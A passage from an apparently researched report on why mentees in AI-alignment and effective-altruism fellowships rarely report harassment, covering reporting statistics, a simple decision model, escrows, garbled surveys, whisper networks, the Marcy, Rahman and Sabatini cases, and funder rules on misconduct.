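Journalists also look for striking cases. TIME reported attendance of more than 6,000 at effective altruism conferences in 2022, and a 2020 survey found that over 70% of the movement's members were men. Suppose 1,800 of the attendees were women. If 1% of them experienced serious misconduct in a year, there would be 18 cases, more than enough for an alarming article. If 10% did, there would be 180, and a reporter with limited time might still find only seven women willing to talk. Seven accounts are compatible with either rate, so they aren't evidence that the movement is worse or better than a university. But how a reporter found a case doesn't make it less likely to be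 true. Without TIME's article, the boards might never have investigated Cotton-Barratt.

The disputes over details matter most where a case rests on one person's word. If Nonlinear is right about the pay package, one of the complaints against it becomes much weaker. The San Francisco man's denial means there are two incompatible stories, and no finding has established which is true. Cotton-Barratt's corrections have much less effect. Whether the act he described happened before or after the woman arrived at his house, he agrees that he told her about it while she was his guest and that she had less power than he did.

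## Why do mentees so rarely report?

Most people who experience harassment never make a formal complaint, and for many of them that is a reasonable decision. A mentee who complains immediately risks her reference and reputation. Any benefit depends on whether people believe her, which may depend on whether anyone else complains too.

### How many people complain

In the University of Texas System, 2.2% of students who had experienced sexual harassment reported it to the university, and 3.2% told someone in authority there, according to the National Academies. Rosenthal and colleagues found a reporting rate of 6.4% among graduate students, and an older study found 6% among university faculty and staff. Women of colour report less often than white women.

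At such rates, a fellowship's staff could learn very little from a lack of complaints. Suppose ten fellows were harassed and each independently had a 6.4% chance of reporting it. The chance that staff received no reports would be 0.936¹⁰, or about 52%.

Figures for other workplaces vary more. According to the National Academies, 25% of harassed employees file a formal report. A 2016 report from the EEOC, the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, puts the share at 6–13%, although both cite the same 2008 review. The studies the EEOC lists range from 2% among university staff and students to 17–20% among Latinas at various companies, so 25% looks too high.

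People are more likely to report serious misconduct. In a study of law enforcement that the EEOC cites, women almost never reported sexist hostility. They formally reported unwanted touching 8% of the time, and 30% of those who experienced sexual coercion reported it.

Most people who are harassed cope without reporting it. In one large survey dataset, 74% of harassed women avoided the harasser, 73% detached themselves psychologically, and 30% tried to appease him by making up an excuse for his behaviour. A mentee who has to meet her mentor every week can't easily avoid him. Almost all of this research concerns harassment based on sex, so mentees may report bullying at a different rate.

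### What happens to people who speak up

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from a 2003 study by Cortina and Magley, who surveyed 1,167 US federal employees. The EEOC reports that 75% of those who spoke out about mistreatment at work experienced some form of retaliation. Retaliation was more common against people who had lower rank or were mistreated more often. The figure covers mistreatment in general and includes social as well as professional retaliation, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of these people lost a job or a promotion.

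Mindy Bergman, who studied reporting among 6,417 members of the US military, told the EEOC that helpful and hurtful responses to reports were about equally common. But even a good response did not undo the damage, and Bergman concluded that reporting was "a gamble that is not worth taking" for a person's own well-being. In *Written Testimony of Lilia Cortina* (2016), Cortina likewise argued that not reporting is the most reasonable course in many organisations. She still thought organisations need reporting systems, though not as their only remedy.

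In an interview for the National Academies, a doctor described retaliation during her residency. She said that when she reported harassment to the director of the site where she worked, he told her she sounded like his ex-wife, whom everyone knew he hated. He then began giving her failing grades where he had given good ones before.

Fear of retaliation discourages complaints. In a 2021 survey of US federal employees, people who perceived a greater threat of retaliation or harm were much less likely to intend to complain formally. Non-disclosure agreements made no significant difference.

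Staying silent can also harm a mentee. Another woman told the interviewers that she had left a major research project because her mentor had raped her. The project was part of an organisation that mentors early-career researchers. Her supervisors never learned why she had left, and she thought they saw her as a failure and had stopped inviting her to projects. Chikhale, Duncombe and Larsen, in a paper listed by the American Economic Association, estimate that Danish workers earned about 5% less after experiencing sexual harassment, largely because those who moved to a new firm lost earnings. This loss results from the harassment itself, so someone who leaves without reporting it may still lose income.

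### The choice as a calculation

A simple model treats reporting as a bet. A mentee reports when

p × B > r × R + L

Here p is the chance that the people in charge believe the mentee and act, and B is what she gains if they do. The chance of retaliation is r, R is the harm it would do, and L is the support she expects to lose in any case, from her mentor or from friends who take his side.

Suppose a fellow, Ines, has a mentor who makes sexual comments in their one-to-one meetings. She suspects he does the same to Ruth, his other fellow. The numbers below are invented, and a successful complaint is worth 100 points to Ines.

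| | Ines reports alone | Ines and Ruth both report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that staff believe her and act | 20% | 70% |
| Expected benefit (chance × 100) | 20 | 70 |
| Chance of retaliation | 50% | 30% |
| Expected harm from retaliation (chance × 100) | 50 | 30 |
| Lost support | 10 | 10 |
| Expected result | −40 | +30 |

If Ines were the only target, she would stay silent, even though her complaint would be true. Reporting would be worthwhile for her only if its chance of success were above 60%. If the programme halved the risk of retaliation, that threshold would fall to 35%.

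Ines and Ruth each gain 30 points if both report, but one who reports alone loses 40, and Ines doesn't know what Ruth will do. If q is the chance that Ruth reports, Ines expects to gain from reporting when 30q − 40(1 − q) > 0, so q must be above about 57%. Ruth faces the same calculation. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to report, both stay silent and end up worse off than if both had reported.

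Waiting is even more attractive if Ruth might solve the problem alone. Suppose a successful complaint by Ruth would be worth 80 points to Ines, because the mentor would lose his position and Ines would have risked nothing. Ruth's 20% chance of succeeding alone is then worth 16 points to Ines. Ines now has to be about 74% sure that Ruth will report before reporting herself.

The two could agree to report together, but whoever raises the subject first has to trust the other not to tell their mentor, and he could later claim that they made up the story together. The model also leaves out motives such as a sense of duty. Ines might report to protect next year's fellows, even if it left her worse off.

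*Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) presents a formal model in which people underreport because they aren't sure that others will come forward and confirm a pattern. Underreporting occurs in the model only when misconduct is widespread. Cheng explains in Tuck School of Business' *Game Theory and the #MeToo Movement* that even when a manager's behaviour is an open secret, a victim doesn't know whether anyone will support her, and he can still retaliate. Ines could be certain that their mentor harasses Ruth and still doubt that Ruth will say so. The risk of retaliation may be enough to keep a lone target quiet, even though she has no other victims to wait for.

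Waiting can also make a complaint less believable. Lee and Suen (2018), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, assume that victims and liars have the same amount to gain and lose by accusing someone. Accusations are still informative in their model because offenders tend to reoffend, so a real victim has more reason than a liar to expect support from someone else. The model also explains why victims often delay and why the public is right to give delayed reports less weight. One intuitive reason to discount them is that a liar can also wait for someone else's accusation and then join in at little risk.

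The woman in the Cotton-Barratt case waited about three years or more to tell Wise about his remark. The delay did little to weaken her account because he admitted making the remark. If a mentor denies everything, the same delay could count against the mentee.

### Pressures in alignment research

Several features of alignment mentoring probably give mentees more to lose by reporting. The table separates what people have described from what is only likely. One of its sources is an account by an anonymous group of women who worked in technology in the Bay Area, some of them in AI. Their allegations present only their side and may overlap with earlier accounts.

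| Pressure | Described in first-person accounts | Inferred for fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternative mentors | Women told TIME they feared the few people who controlled jobs | Leaving a mentor may mean changing subject |
| Visas | Lucretia alleges that some men exploit women's visa worries to silence them | A fellow from abroad may think a complaint could end her stay |
| Housing | The anonymous women allege that they lost places in community houses after sexual assaults | A fellow may fear losing programme housing |
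| Doubt about whether conduct "counts" | They allege that others pressed them to agree it wasn't really assault | A fellow may not know what a mentor is allowed to do |
| Friends in common | They describe exclusion from events and group chats | The staff who receive complaints may be the mentor's friends |
| Fear of harming important work | Bloomberg's anonymous source said others told her that such allegations held back AI safety | A fellow may protect a mentor whose research she thinks vital |

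The small number of mentors is probably the most important of these pressures, because it makes reporting riskier and reduces what a mentee can gain from it. The National Academies warn that in small, specialised fields a reputation as a complainer can follow a woman to the few similar programmes and jobs. A harassed student who leaves a laboratory may have to start a new line of research, so she can lose a year's work even if staff believe her complaint.

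A fellow may not report her mentor because she fears losing her visa or housing. If the programme provides them, the mentor can't cancel either, but a fellow who has just arrived in the country may not know that.

Doubt about what counts as misconduct probably deters reports most in cases of sexist remarks, which people rarely call harassment, and bullying. Someone who has never had a research mentor may struggle to tell harsh feedback from bullying.

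The mission's effect on reporting is harder to predict. A fellow who thinks her mentor's work could prevent a catastrophe may decide that her own treatment matters less. The anonymous women argue instead that people who disregard others' dignity shouldn't be shaping AI, which gives anyone who agrees with them another reason to report.

Short fellowships also discourage reporting. After nine weeks of a twelve-week fellowship, a fellow has only three weeks of better treatment to gain from a complaint, but she may need her mentor's reference for years. Most of the benefit would go to his next fellows, whom she may never meet.

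Some evidence suggests that not everyone in these communities is afraid to speak. Two effective altruists wrote that speaking their minds had never harmed them. One knew people who had been less fortunate, and suspected that being a white man with a technical job in AI safety had helped. But both were discussing unpopular opinions, which may be much safer to voice than a complaint about a mentor.

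### Anonymous forms and escrows

An anonymous form is the simplest way to reduce the risk of retaliation, but a mentor with only one or two fellows could often tell who had written the complaint. Leaving out the mentor's name would protect the fellow, but staff could then do little about the mentor. Staff also can't ask an anonymous writer questions unless the form allows replies, and the mentor can't properly answer an accusation without details. Anonymous forms work better for conduct in front of a group, where any of a dozen people could have complained.

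Who receives the form also matters. *Sexual harassment at work* (Corbett, Warner and colleagues, 2026) examines what people who had experienced harassment thought employers should do. One recommendation from its findings is to set up an independent body to take reports.

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the *information escrow* in 2012 to address the problem of people waiting for each other to report first. Someone deposits a complaint with a third party, who releases it only when a set condition is met, usually a second complaint about the same person. Callisto, a US nonprofit, built a matching service for college students on this principle.

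In the example, an escrow would remove the worst outcome for Ines. If she deposits a complaint and Ruth doesn't, nobody sees it and she loses nothing. If both deposit one, each expects to gain 30 points. So Ines should deposit a complaint however unlikely she thinks Ruth is to do the same, as long as she trusts the escrow to keep her secret.

But if Ruth doesn't exist, the complaint stays in the escrow forever. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) found that this could be common at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In production teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment by a supervisor, the chance that a second worker did too was only 8%. For threats it was 17%. The survey covered only some of each team, about seven workers on average, so it will have missed some second victims. Even so, a rule requiring two complaints would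 have missed most of the cases it found.

Escrows are most useful against mentors with many victims. Suppose a mentor has six fellows and each victim has a 30% chance of making a deposit. The chance of a match is 9% if he harasses two of them and 58% if he harasses all six.

Requiring a second victim is also open to objection on principle. Ferzan (2022) criticises the same tendency in criminal justice, where a victim may not get justice unless the offender has harmed someone else. She also worries that combining accusations can be unfair to the accused when the reasoning behind it is poor. Making a false deposit in an escrow also carries almost no risk, so two friends with a grudge could produce a match. Cheng and Hsiaw find that confidential "holding tanks" can encourage reporting, but can also be ineffective or backfire. A match is a good reason for staff to investigate, but they should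 still check whether the two accounts are independent.

### Surveys with added noise

To test a different kind of protection, Boudreau and colleagues telephoned workers at two of the manufacturer's plants, outside working hours, and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Of the workers they tried to recruit, 63% took part. The analysis covers 2,143 people. It excludes one worker who was under 18 and everyone surveyed by an interviewer who had not followed the procedure.

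The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some answered direct questions. For others, the system kept every "yes" but changed about one in five "no" answers to "yes", a method the researchers call *hard garbling*. The interviewer explained this beforehand, so workers knew that a recorded "yes" would not prove they had complained.

| Conduct by the supervisor | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
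|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

The researchers had already subtracted the false "yes" answers from these results. If a share s of the recorded answers is "yes" and the system changes a share π of the "no" answers to "yes", the share of people who meant to say "yes" is (s − π) / (1 − π). For example, if 26.2% of the recorded answers were "yes" and π was 20%, about 7.7% of workers meant to say "yes", which matches the estimate for sexual harassment.

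A worker has some protection even if her recorded "yes" leaks. By the same numbers, the chance that she really said yes would be 7.7 / 26.2, or about 29%. A supervisor would still have more reason to suspect her than a worker with a recorded "no", but if he assumed she had said yes, he would probably be wrong.

Two other changes had much smaller effects, and neither significantly increased reporting overall. Some interviewers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies to build trust, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor.

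The experiment is strong evidence that fear of exposure suppresses honest answers, because chance decided who got which version. Part of the effect may still have come from the introduction, which assured workers that it was safe to report an issue. The researchers considered this possibility too. They assumed that nobody would invent harassment, which is plausible where complaining carries a stigma but may not hold everywhere. Garment workers in Bangladesh differ from research fellows in many ways, so the size of the effect may not be the same for fellows.

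An older method has respondents roll a die in private to decide whether to answer truthfully or just say "yes". Respondents control the randomness themselves, but frightened people often ignore the die and say "no". If everyone does that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this problem, but respondents have to trust whoever runs the survey.

The main difficulty for a fellowship is its small size. Suppose 12 of 120 fellows intend to report that a mentor bullied them, and everyone answers. If the system changes each "no" to "yes" with an independent 20% chance, the estimate would usually fall between about 2% and 18%, although the true figure is 10%. The programme could instead choose exactly 24 fellows at random beforehand and record "yes" for them whatever they say. This narrows the range to about 7–13%, but gives fellows slightly weaker protection if the data leak.

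Even a precise estimate would not identify a guilty mentor. A mentor with two fellows could easily have a "yes" recorded against him when both had said "no", so a programme could never fairly sanction him on that basis. The method can alert staff to a problem they haven't heard about, but they can't deal with a particular mentor until someone makes a complaint.

### Whisper networks

Many people who won't complain formally will warn a friend. A *whisper network* is a set of private warnings about a person, shared between people who trust each other. In interviews for the National Academies, women in science, engineering and medicine said that colleagues often knew who had a history of harassment, and that men and women passed on warnings. In *Beyond #MeToo*, Tuerkheimer (2019) argues that informal accusations can achieve important things that official systems don't, but that their rise should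 concern lawyers.

A warning about a mentor is useful to an applicant who hears it before she ranks mentors, because she can easily choose someone else. If she is already working with him, it may come too late. But the National Academies point out that women who avoid certain laboratories or advisors have fewer chances to succeed, while the men they avoid keep their positions.

Warnings shared within a network often don't reach the people who most need them. A newcomer from another country may know nobody in the field except her mentor, and women may not think to warn a man. If well-connected applicants avoid a mentor, he may choose from people who haven't heard the warnings, which shifts some of the risk from people in the network to outsiders.

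Whisper networks can also wrong the accused. A mentor who doesn't know about a rumour can't answer it, and nobody is responsible for correcting it if it is false. Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. If three people warn an applicant about the same mentor, she may think three fellows had bad experiences, when all three heard one story from the same source. She can guard against this by asking each of them how they know, but the answer may identify someone who spoke in confidence.

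The same channels can carry rumours about people who complain. The anonymous women from the Bay Area allege that after they were sexually assaulted, others circulated warnings about them and documents about their character and mental health. A mentor with many friends in the field can spread such a warning much further than a fellow who arrived three months ago can.

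## What did misconduct cases in academic science teach universities and funders?

Some universities and research institutes did little about misconduct by a senior scientist until press coverage or a large group of complainants forced them to act. Major funders now tie their grants to how institutions handle harassment and bullying, which gives institutions a reason to act sooner. But trainees can lose their projects when an institution removes a senior scientist, and grant rules have little effect on a scientist with private money.

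### Geoff Marcy and the quiet warning

In June 2015 the University of California, Berkeley, concluded after an investigation that Geoffrey Marcy, a leading astronomer there, had broken its rules on sexual harassment. The investigators' report covered four formal complaints, the earliest from April 2011, and incidents spanning more than ten years, according to Physics Today's *UC Berkeley releases report on Geoffrey Marcy sexual harassment investigation* (2015). The university upheld complaints that he had groped, kissed, touched and massaged female students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Berkeley astronomer accused of sexually harassing students resigns* (2015).

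Berkeley gave Marcy guidelines on his behaviour and warned that breaking them could lead to suspension or dismissal, but it did not announce its findings. The public learned of them on 9 October 2015, when BuzzFeed News published *Famous Berkeley Astronomer Violated Sexual Harassment Policies Over Many Years* (Ghorayshi, 2015). Marcy had apologised publicly, though KTVU's *UC Berkeley astronomy professor accused of harrassment resigns* reports that he did not agree with every complaint.

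The university defended its decision by saying that Marcy now faced zero tolerance and had lost procedural protections that all other faculty members have, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. His colleagues in the astronomy department replied that he could not do a faculty member's job and asked the university to reconsider. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students also called for his removal, according to Astronomy's *Famous exoplanet scientist steps down after sexually harassing students* (2015). He resigned on 14 October, five days after the BuzzFeed article.

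Berkeley's defence has some merit, because without those protections the university could have dismissed Marcy more easily if he had offended again. But the warning would have protected the next student only if she was willing to complain. The incidents took place between 2001 and 2010 and involved students who had since graduated, according to Scientific American's *Leading Astronomer Violated Sexual Harassment Policies, Investigation Finds*. The earliest formal complaint in the investigators' report came about ten years after the first incident, so a penalty that depended on another complaint might not have taken effect for years.

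The findings were the same in October as in June, but publicity changed the outcome because Marcy's colleagues and students could now object to the penalty.

### Nazneen Rahman and the letter with 45 names

In a letter, 45 current and former employees accused Rahman, a geneticist at the Institute of Cancer Research (ICR) in London, of serious and repeated bullying and harassment. Of these, 22 said they had been direct targets. The allegations went back 12 years and included damage to people's careers, according to Civil Society's *Professor at cancer research charity steps down following bullying claims* (2018).

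The institute received the allegations in November 2017, gave Rahman a leave of absence and hired a law firm to investigate. According to ICR (2018), the firm had to establish whether evidence supported the allegations, not choose a penalty. A panel at the institute then concluded that some allegations were strong enough for a disciplinary hearing. The institute discussed this with Rahman in July 2018, and she resigned that month. The panel's published conclusion is therefore that she had a case to answer, not that she bullied anyone.

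*Prominent geneticist loses £3.5m grant over charges of bullying* (Hawkes, 2018) reported that Wellcome withdrew a £3.5 million grant from Rahman in August 2018. The decision showed that a scientist could lose funding over bullying allegations even after resigning, but a funder that acts at this stage may punish someone whom a full hearing would have cleared.

The letter also meant that nobody had to complain alone, which was what kept Ines and Ruth silent in the earlier example. It still came late if the bullying had begun 12 years before. The institute admitted that it "could have done more" for staff who had come to it with concerns.

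### David Sabatini and the undisclosed relationship

The case of the biologist David Sabatini is the most similar of the three to an alignment fellowship, and the most disputed. The undisputed facts come mainly from the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. Sabatini was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and ran one of the largest laboratories at the Whitehead Institute, an independent research institute affiliated with MIT.

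Kristin Knouse was a graduate student when she met Sabatini in 2012, and he served on her thesis committee. With his support she won a Whitehead fellowship, which gave her her own small laboratory. They began a sexual relationship in April 2018, and their encounters continued until January 2020. Sabatini became director of the fellowship programme in 2018 and agreed to be her mentor in 2019. From at least August 2018, Whitehead's policies banned even consensual relationships between people with unequal power. He says that the relationship was consensual, and she says that he coerced her.

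The investigation did not start with the relationship. In an anonymous staff survey that began in December 2020, people named Sabatini's laboratory as having a sexualised and retaliatory culture, and two former members complained in January 2021. Whitehead hired a law firm, whose investigators concluded that he had:

- taken part in sexist and sexualised discussions with laboratory members
- made people afraid of retaliation and discouraged them from complaining outside the laboratory
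- interfered with the investigation
- used his status to facilitate a secret relationship with Knouse, which he at first denied to the investigators.

They did not decide whether the relationship was consensual, because they thought that was outside their task.

Sabatini resigned from Whitehead on 20 August 2021. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which employed him and funded his research, dismissed him the same day. According to *他53岁丢掉名校教职，5年后诽谤案胜诉* (张, 2026), MIT put him on leave, and he resigned in 2022 after three senior officials recommended revoking his tenure. He denies harassing anyone and says that Knouse accused him because he had rejected her.

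Sabatini sued Knouse, Whitehead and its director in October 2021. After a hearing in September 2025, the Superior Court ruled for Whitehead and the director. The judge found that Whitehead could reasonably conclude that Sabatini had broken the policies, but did not decide whether he had. The judge added that the other misconduct justified action against him even without the relationship.

On 16 October 2026, a jury found that Knouse had defamed Sabatini and interfered with his work, and awarded him $6 million, according to *Former MIT Biologist Sabatini Wins $6M Defamation Suit* (Custer, 2026). IBTimes UK's *MIT Scientist David Sabatini Wins $6 Million* (2026) reported that the jurors also rejected her counterclaims. Interest had raised the sum to $9.6 million by mid-November, according to *Defamed MIT Professor Seeks to Block Accuser From Disposing of Assets* (Whitford, 2026). Knouse's lawyers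 intend to appeal.

More than four dozen scientists then asked MIT to review David Sabatini's case, according to The College Fix's *Scientists defend David Sabatini, call on MIT to review case* (2026). On 1 December, The College Fix reported in *MIT refuses to reinstate tenure of world renowned cancer researcher David Sabatini* (2026) that MIT had refused to restore his tenure.

The verdict conflicts with Knouse's account but not with every finding against Sabatini. A consensual relationship would still have broken Whitehead's policy, and the jury did not have to decide whether Sabatini misled the investigators about the relationship or tolerated sexual talk in his laboratory. But it would be wrong to describe Knouse's allegation of coercion as established unless a higher court reverses the verdict.

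The two sides also disagree about whether Knouse depended on Sabatini. His lawyer says there was no power imbalance, because she had her own laboratory, grant and trainee. A lawyer who specialises in harassment cases called that argument absurd, given Sabatini's seniority. Sabatini testified that he viewed Knouse as a "peer" but had "more power relative to her". A MATS fellow who leads her own project could be in the same position if her mentor's opinion still affects her next job.

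### What people can be sued for

Knouse's case shows that a private warning about a mentor can end in court. The statements at issue included messages to friends and colleagues as well as what she told investigators. Under Massachusetts law, a statement can be defamatory even if only one other person receives it.

Before the trial, the Superior Court ruled that a jury could read her use of words such as "rapist" and "assaulted" as claims of fact. It treated her statements that she felt abused, coerced or manipulated as opinions, so Sabatini could not sue over them. Statements to an employer's investigators have some extra protection, but the speaker loses it if, for example, they knew the statement was false or spread it too widely.

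The lawyers disagree about how the verdict will affect reporting, according to WRGA's *Ex-MIT professor wins $6M after sex claims wrecked career* (2026). Knouse's lawyer said the risk of a lawsuit "kills the willingness of anyone to participate in an investigation". Sabatini's lawyer replied that the verdict has no bearing on people who report truthfully.

Sabatini's lawyer has a point about the law, since a defamation plaintiff in Massachusetts has to prove that the statement was false. But a mentee who tells the truth may fear that a jury won't believe her, and this case took five years to reach a verdict. In the earlier model of reporting as a bet, a possible lawsuit adds to the harm she expects from retaliation.

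Mentors also face more legal risk. In May 2026, the state's highest court held in *David M. Sabatini vs. Kristin A. Knouse & others* (Wendlandt, 2026) that someone sexually harassed in education can sue the harasser personally, not only the institution. The ruling revived one of the counterclaims that the jury later rejected. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, mentors and fellowship directors can now be personally liable for damages and legal fees.

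The court did not decide whether a Whitehead fellow counts as a "student" or whether Whitehead counts as an educational institution. The same questions would arise for an independent alignment fellowship in Massachusetts.

### What happens to the trainees

Public accounts of these cases cover the accused scientists in far more detail than the people who worked for them. The Sabatini case shows most clearly how many people one scientist's departure can affect. He supervised 30 to 40 people, including administrative staff, and helped current and former trainees with recommendation letters, publications, funding and contacts. When he closed the laboratory, its members needed somewhere else to work. His letters were probably also worth less afterward, even to people who had never had a problem with him.

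A funder's penalty can affect other people in the same way. Grants as large as Rahman's usually pay for staff as well as equipment, so some of the people who complained may lose their jobs if the funder withdraws one. The bullying itself may already have damaged their careers, as the letter to the institute alleged.

This collateral harm discourages reports because a complaint can cost the mentee something even if it succeeds. In the earlier model, let C be the value of the project, funding and contacts she loses if the mentor goes. She then reports when

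p × (B − C) > r × R + L

When Ines and Ruth both reported, each expected to gain 30 points. If losing their mentor also takes 40 points from each of them, the expected gain falls to 0.7 × 60 − 40, or 2 points. If it takes more than about 43 points, both stay silent, even if each is certain the other would report.

Colleagues have something to lose as well. If one of 35 people in a laboratory complains and the laboratory closes, the other 34 may blame her. Some may defend their supervisor to investigators because they need his reference. Others may sincerely think well of him, so support for him isn't proof of pressure. But an investigator should ask what each witness would lose if the supervisor left.

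Institutions can reduce this harm by separating the project from the person who leads it. They can appoint a new leader and keep the staff, or pay students who are looking for another supervisor. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, replaced 14 lead scientists on its grants in 2018 because of concerns related to sexual harassment, according to The Scientist. Replacing the lead scientist gives trainees a better chance of finishing their work than cancelling the grant.

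### What funders changed

Before 2018, a university that disciplined a successful scientist could lose him and his grants, and it might face no penalty for ignoring a complaint. Funders tried to change these incentives.

Wellcome announced its misconduct policy in May 2018, three months before it withdrew Rahman's grant. The Scientist reported that the policy required institutions to investigate allegations promptly, report misconduct to Wellcome and have clear rules on behaviour. An institution that did not comply could be temporarily banned from applying for grants. This gives managers a reason to act on misconduct in one laboratory, because their inaction could cost every other laboratory money.

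In October 2018, the US National Science Foundation began requiring institutions to notify it within ten business days if they found that the leader of a grant had committed harassment. Institutions also had to report putting a grant leader on leave because of an investigation, so the foundation could learn of a serious case before the institution had reached a finding.

Congress later made reporting to NIH compulsory. Since July 2022, institutions have had to notify NIH within 30 days when they remove or discipline a senior scientist on a grant because of concerns about harassment, bullying, retaliation or hostile working conditions (NIH, 2022). In March 2026, NIH repeated the deadline and said that institutions must report even if the matter is unresolved (NIH, 2026). They must name the person, describe the concerns and, if known, give the actions they have taken and the possible effect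 on the research.

Most of NIH's published numbers predate this duty. NIH received more than 300 complaints and removed 75 scientists from their grants between 2018 and June 2021, according to The Scientist's *Sexual Harassment Complaints in Academia Are Up Since 2018*. It had removed nobody for sexual harassment before 2018. By the end of 2021 it had received 390 reports, and more than 62% of them included allegations of sexual harassment, according to The Cancer Letter's *House committee asks NIH about “pervasive culture of sexual harassment” in research* (2022).

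Those numbers show that NIH began to act, but they don't measure whether harassment became more or less common. NIH had changed its complaints process in 2018, which probably encouraged people to come forward. Compulsory reporting started later, so the figures can't show whether it works.

The best evidence on the reporting duty is a federal audit, HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Generally Implemented the Safe Workplace Federal Reporting*. The auditors concluded that NIH had generally put the duty into practice, but they also found that in some sampled cases institutions had reported late and NIH had done nothing about it. NIH had no procedure for dealing with late reports, so institutions had less reason to meet the deadline.

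The duty to report starts only when an institution removes or disciplines someone, so a university that ignores a complaint may have nothing to report. One that gives a professor private guidelines, as Berkeley did with Marcy, might argue that this was not discipline. Mistreated trainees can contact NIH themselves, but they then take on the risks that the duty was meant to shift to the institution.

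### Passing the harasser

In academia, *passing the harasser* means letting someone accused of misconduct leave quietly for a job elsewhere, where nobody knows about the complaints. The institution can avoid a hearing and perhaps a lawsuit, and the scientist can avoid a finding of misconduct. The scientist's next trainees, who had no part in the decision, bear the risk.

None of the three cases is a clear example, because the press covered all of them. But Rahman's resignation before a disciplinary decision shows how easily a departure can leave allegations unresolved. If the institute had kept the matter secret, it could have truthfully but misleadingly told a later employer that there were no disciplinary findings.

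NIH now has rules aimed at this problem, which NIH's *Recent Updates* (2026) sets out. They follow a law signed in February 2026:

- An institution must finish its investigation even if the accused scientist has left. Otherwise it can lose its NIH funding.
- NIH expects to refuse to transfer the scientist's grant to a new institution until the concerns have been resolved to its satisfaction.
- NIH can share the results of investigations with other institutions that it funds.

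The second rule matters because a scientist who brings a large grant is more attractive to a new employer. The third is ambiguous. In one passage of the notice, NIH says it will share investigation reports with any institution it funds, but in another it says it may share relevant information with those that need to know. NIH also says it will respect privacy and due process, so a new employer can't assume it will receive everything.

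Some states and universities screen job applicants for past misconduct. A 2020 Washington State law requires colleges to ask applicants to declare any substantiated findings of sexual misconduct and to let past employers disclose them. In 2018, the University of California, Davis, began asking previous employers about misconduct by people it planned to hire with tenure.

Reference checks for misconduct work only if an earlier employer investigated and recorded the result. They are fairer than relying on rumour, but they miss anyone who left before an investigation began. The duty to finish investigations is therefore more important than the reference check.

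Funding rules also can't stop private donors from supporting a scientist accused of misconduct. Sabatini rebuilt his laboratory in Prague, with a branch in Boston, using money from the investor Bill Ackman and anonymous donors, according to 紫牛新闻's *MIT前教授打贏性骚扰诽谤案 女方须赔偿600万美元* (2026). His case shows that a prominent scientist can continue working without his former employers or funder. It wasn't a case of "passing the harasser", since the allegations were widely known. His supporters can now point to the verdict as evidence that he was wronged.

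Without an official channel, former trainees may try to warn a new employer themselves. Sabatini claimed in court that Knouse had tried to stop other institutions, such as New York University, from hiring him. The judge called his evidence on this "thin" but let the jury decide, and it found that she had interfered with his work. An institution that has investigated properly can pass on a warning much more safely than a junior scientist acting alone.

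### How far the lessons apply to alignment

Alignment fellows depend on one senior person in almost the same way Sabatini's trainees did, since they also want letters, contacts and access to funding from a mentor.

Programmes may also be tempted to protect popular mentors, who are hard to replace. None of the three cases proves that an institution was lenient because the scientist was famous. Berkeley, for instance, may have worried about the procedures for dismissing a tenured professor. But anyone deciding on a complaint knows what the programme would lose if the mentor left, and in alignment they may also believe that losing the mentor's research would make the world less safe.

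The differences between universities and alignment programmes can help or hurt mentees.

| In alignment mentoring | How it can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| No tenure | A programme can stop using a mentor at once | It can drop him without a finding, and another programme can take him on |
| Short programmes | A fellow who leaves a mentor loses weeks of work, not years | The fellowship may end before an investigation does |
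| Few funders | One funder's rules could reach much of the field | One funder's mistake could shut an innocent person out of most grants |
| Often no shared institution | The mentor may not control the fellow's pay | Nobody may have authority over both of them |

Mentors' lack of tenure should help overall, because a programme that hears a credible complaint can decline to invite the mentor back instead of choosing between a weak warning and a long dismissal process. But that is also the easiest way to pass a harasser on to another programme, since the first programme may never write down why it dropped him, and the next would then find no record of the reason.

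Short programmes probably make complaints harder to resolve. Whitehead told Sabatini about its investigation on 26 March 2021 and received the report on 13 August, 20 weeks later. In Rahman's case, about eight months passed before the institute discussed a hearing with her. A fellow who complained on the first day of a 12-week programme would have left before either investigation finished. A smaller case should take less time, but the programme would have to be ready to continue the investigation after the fellow leaves.

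Small groups also leave fewer people to support a complaint. The letter accusing Rahman had 45 names on it, and the size of Sabatini's laboratory gave some protection to people who raised concerns about it in a survey. A mentor who takes two fellows in each of two cohorts a year would need more than five years to supervise 22 people, the number who said that Rahman had bullied them directly. Fellows from different years may never meet. But removing the mentor would disrupt only two projects instead of a whole laboratory.

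Having so few funders could help alignment research most, if those funders choose to use their influence. A rule like Wellcome's in Coefficient Giving's grant agreements could affect many organisations at once. It would have less effect on mentors at large AI companies, whose salaries don't depend on grants. Coefficient's staff also mentor fellows, so Coefficient would need someone independent to judge a complaint against one of them.

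The lack of a shared institution is probably alignment's biggest disadvantage. Whitehead, MIT and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) had similar policies, and Whitehead gave the other two its investigators' report. HHMI dismissed Sabatini a week after the investigators finished the report. In alignment, a fellow may belong to a programme while her mentor works for a company and advises a fund. If the programme finds misconduct, it can end his role as a mentor, but he keeps his job and his influence over grants unless his employer and the fund learn of the finding and act on it.

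## What do alignment programmes' codes of conduct say, and do such codes work?

The published codes of conduct in and around AI safety plainly forbid harassment, but most leave out retaliation, and none of the four compared below mentions mentors. There is little evidence that written rules and complaint procedures reduce harassment by themselves. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) found that the share of women among managers at US companies fell after the companies introduced complaint procedures.

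### Which codes are public

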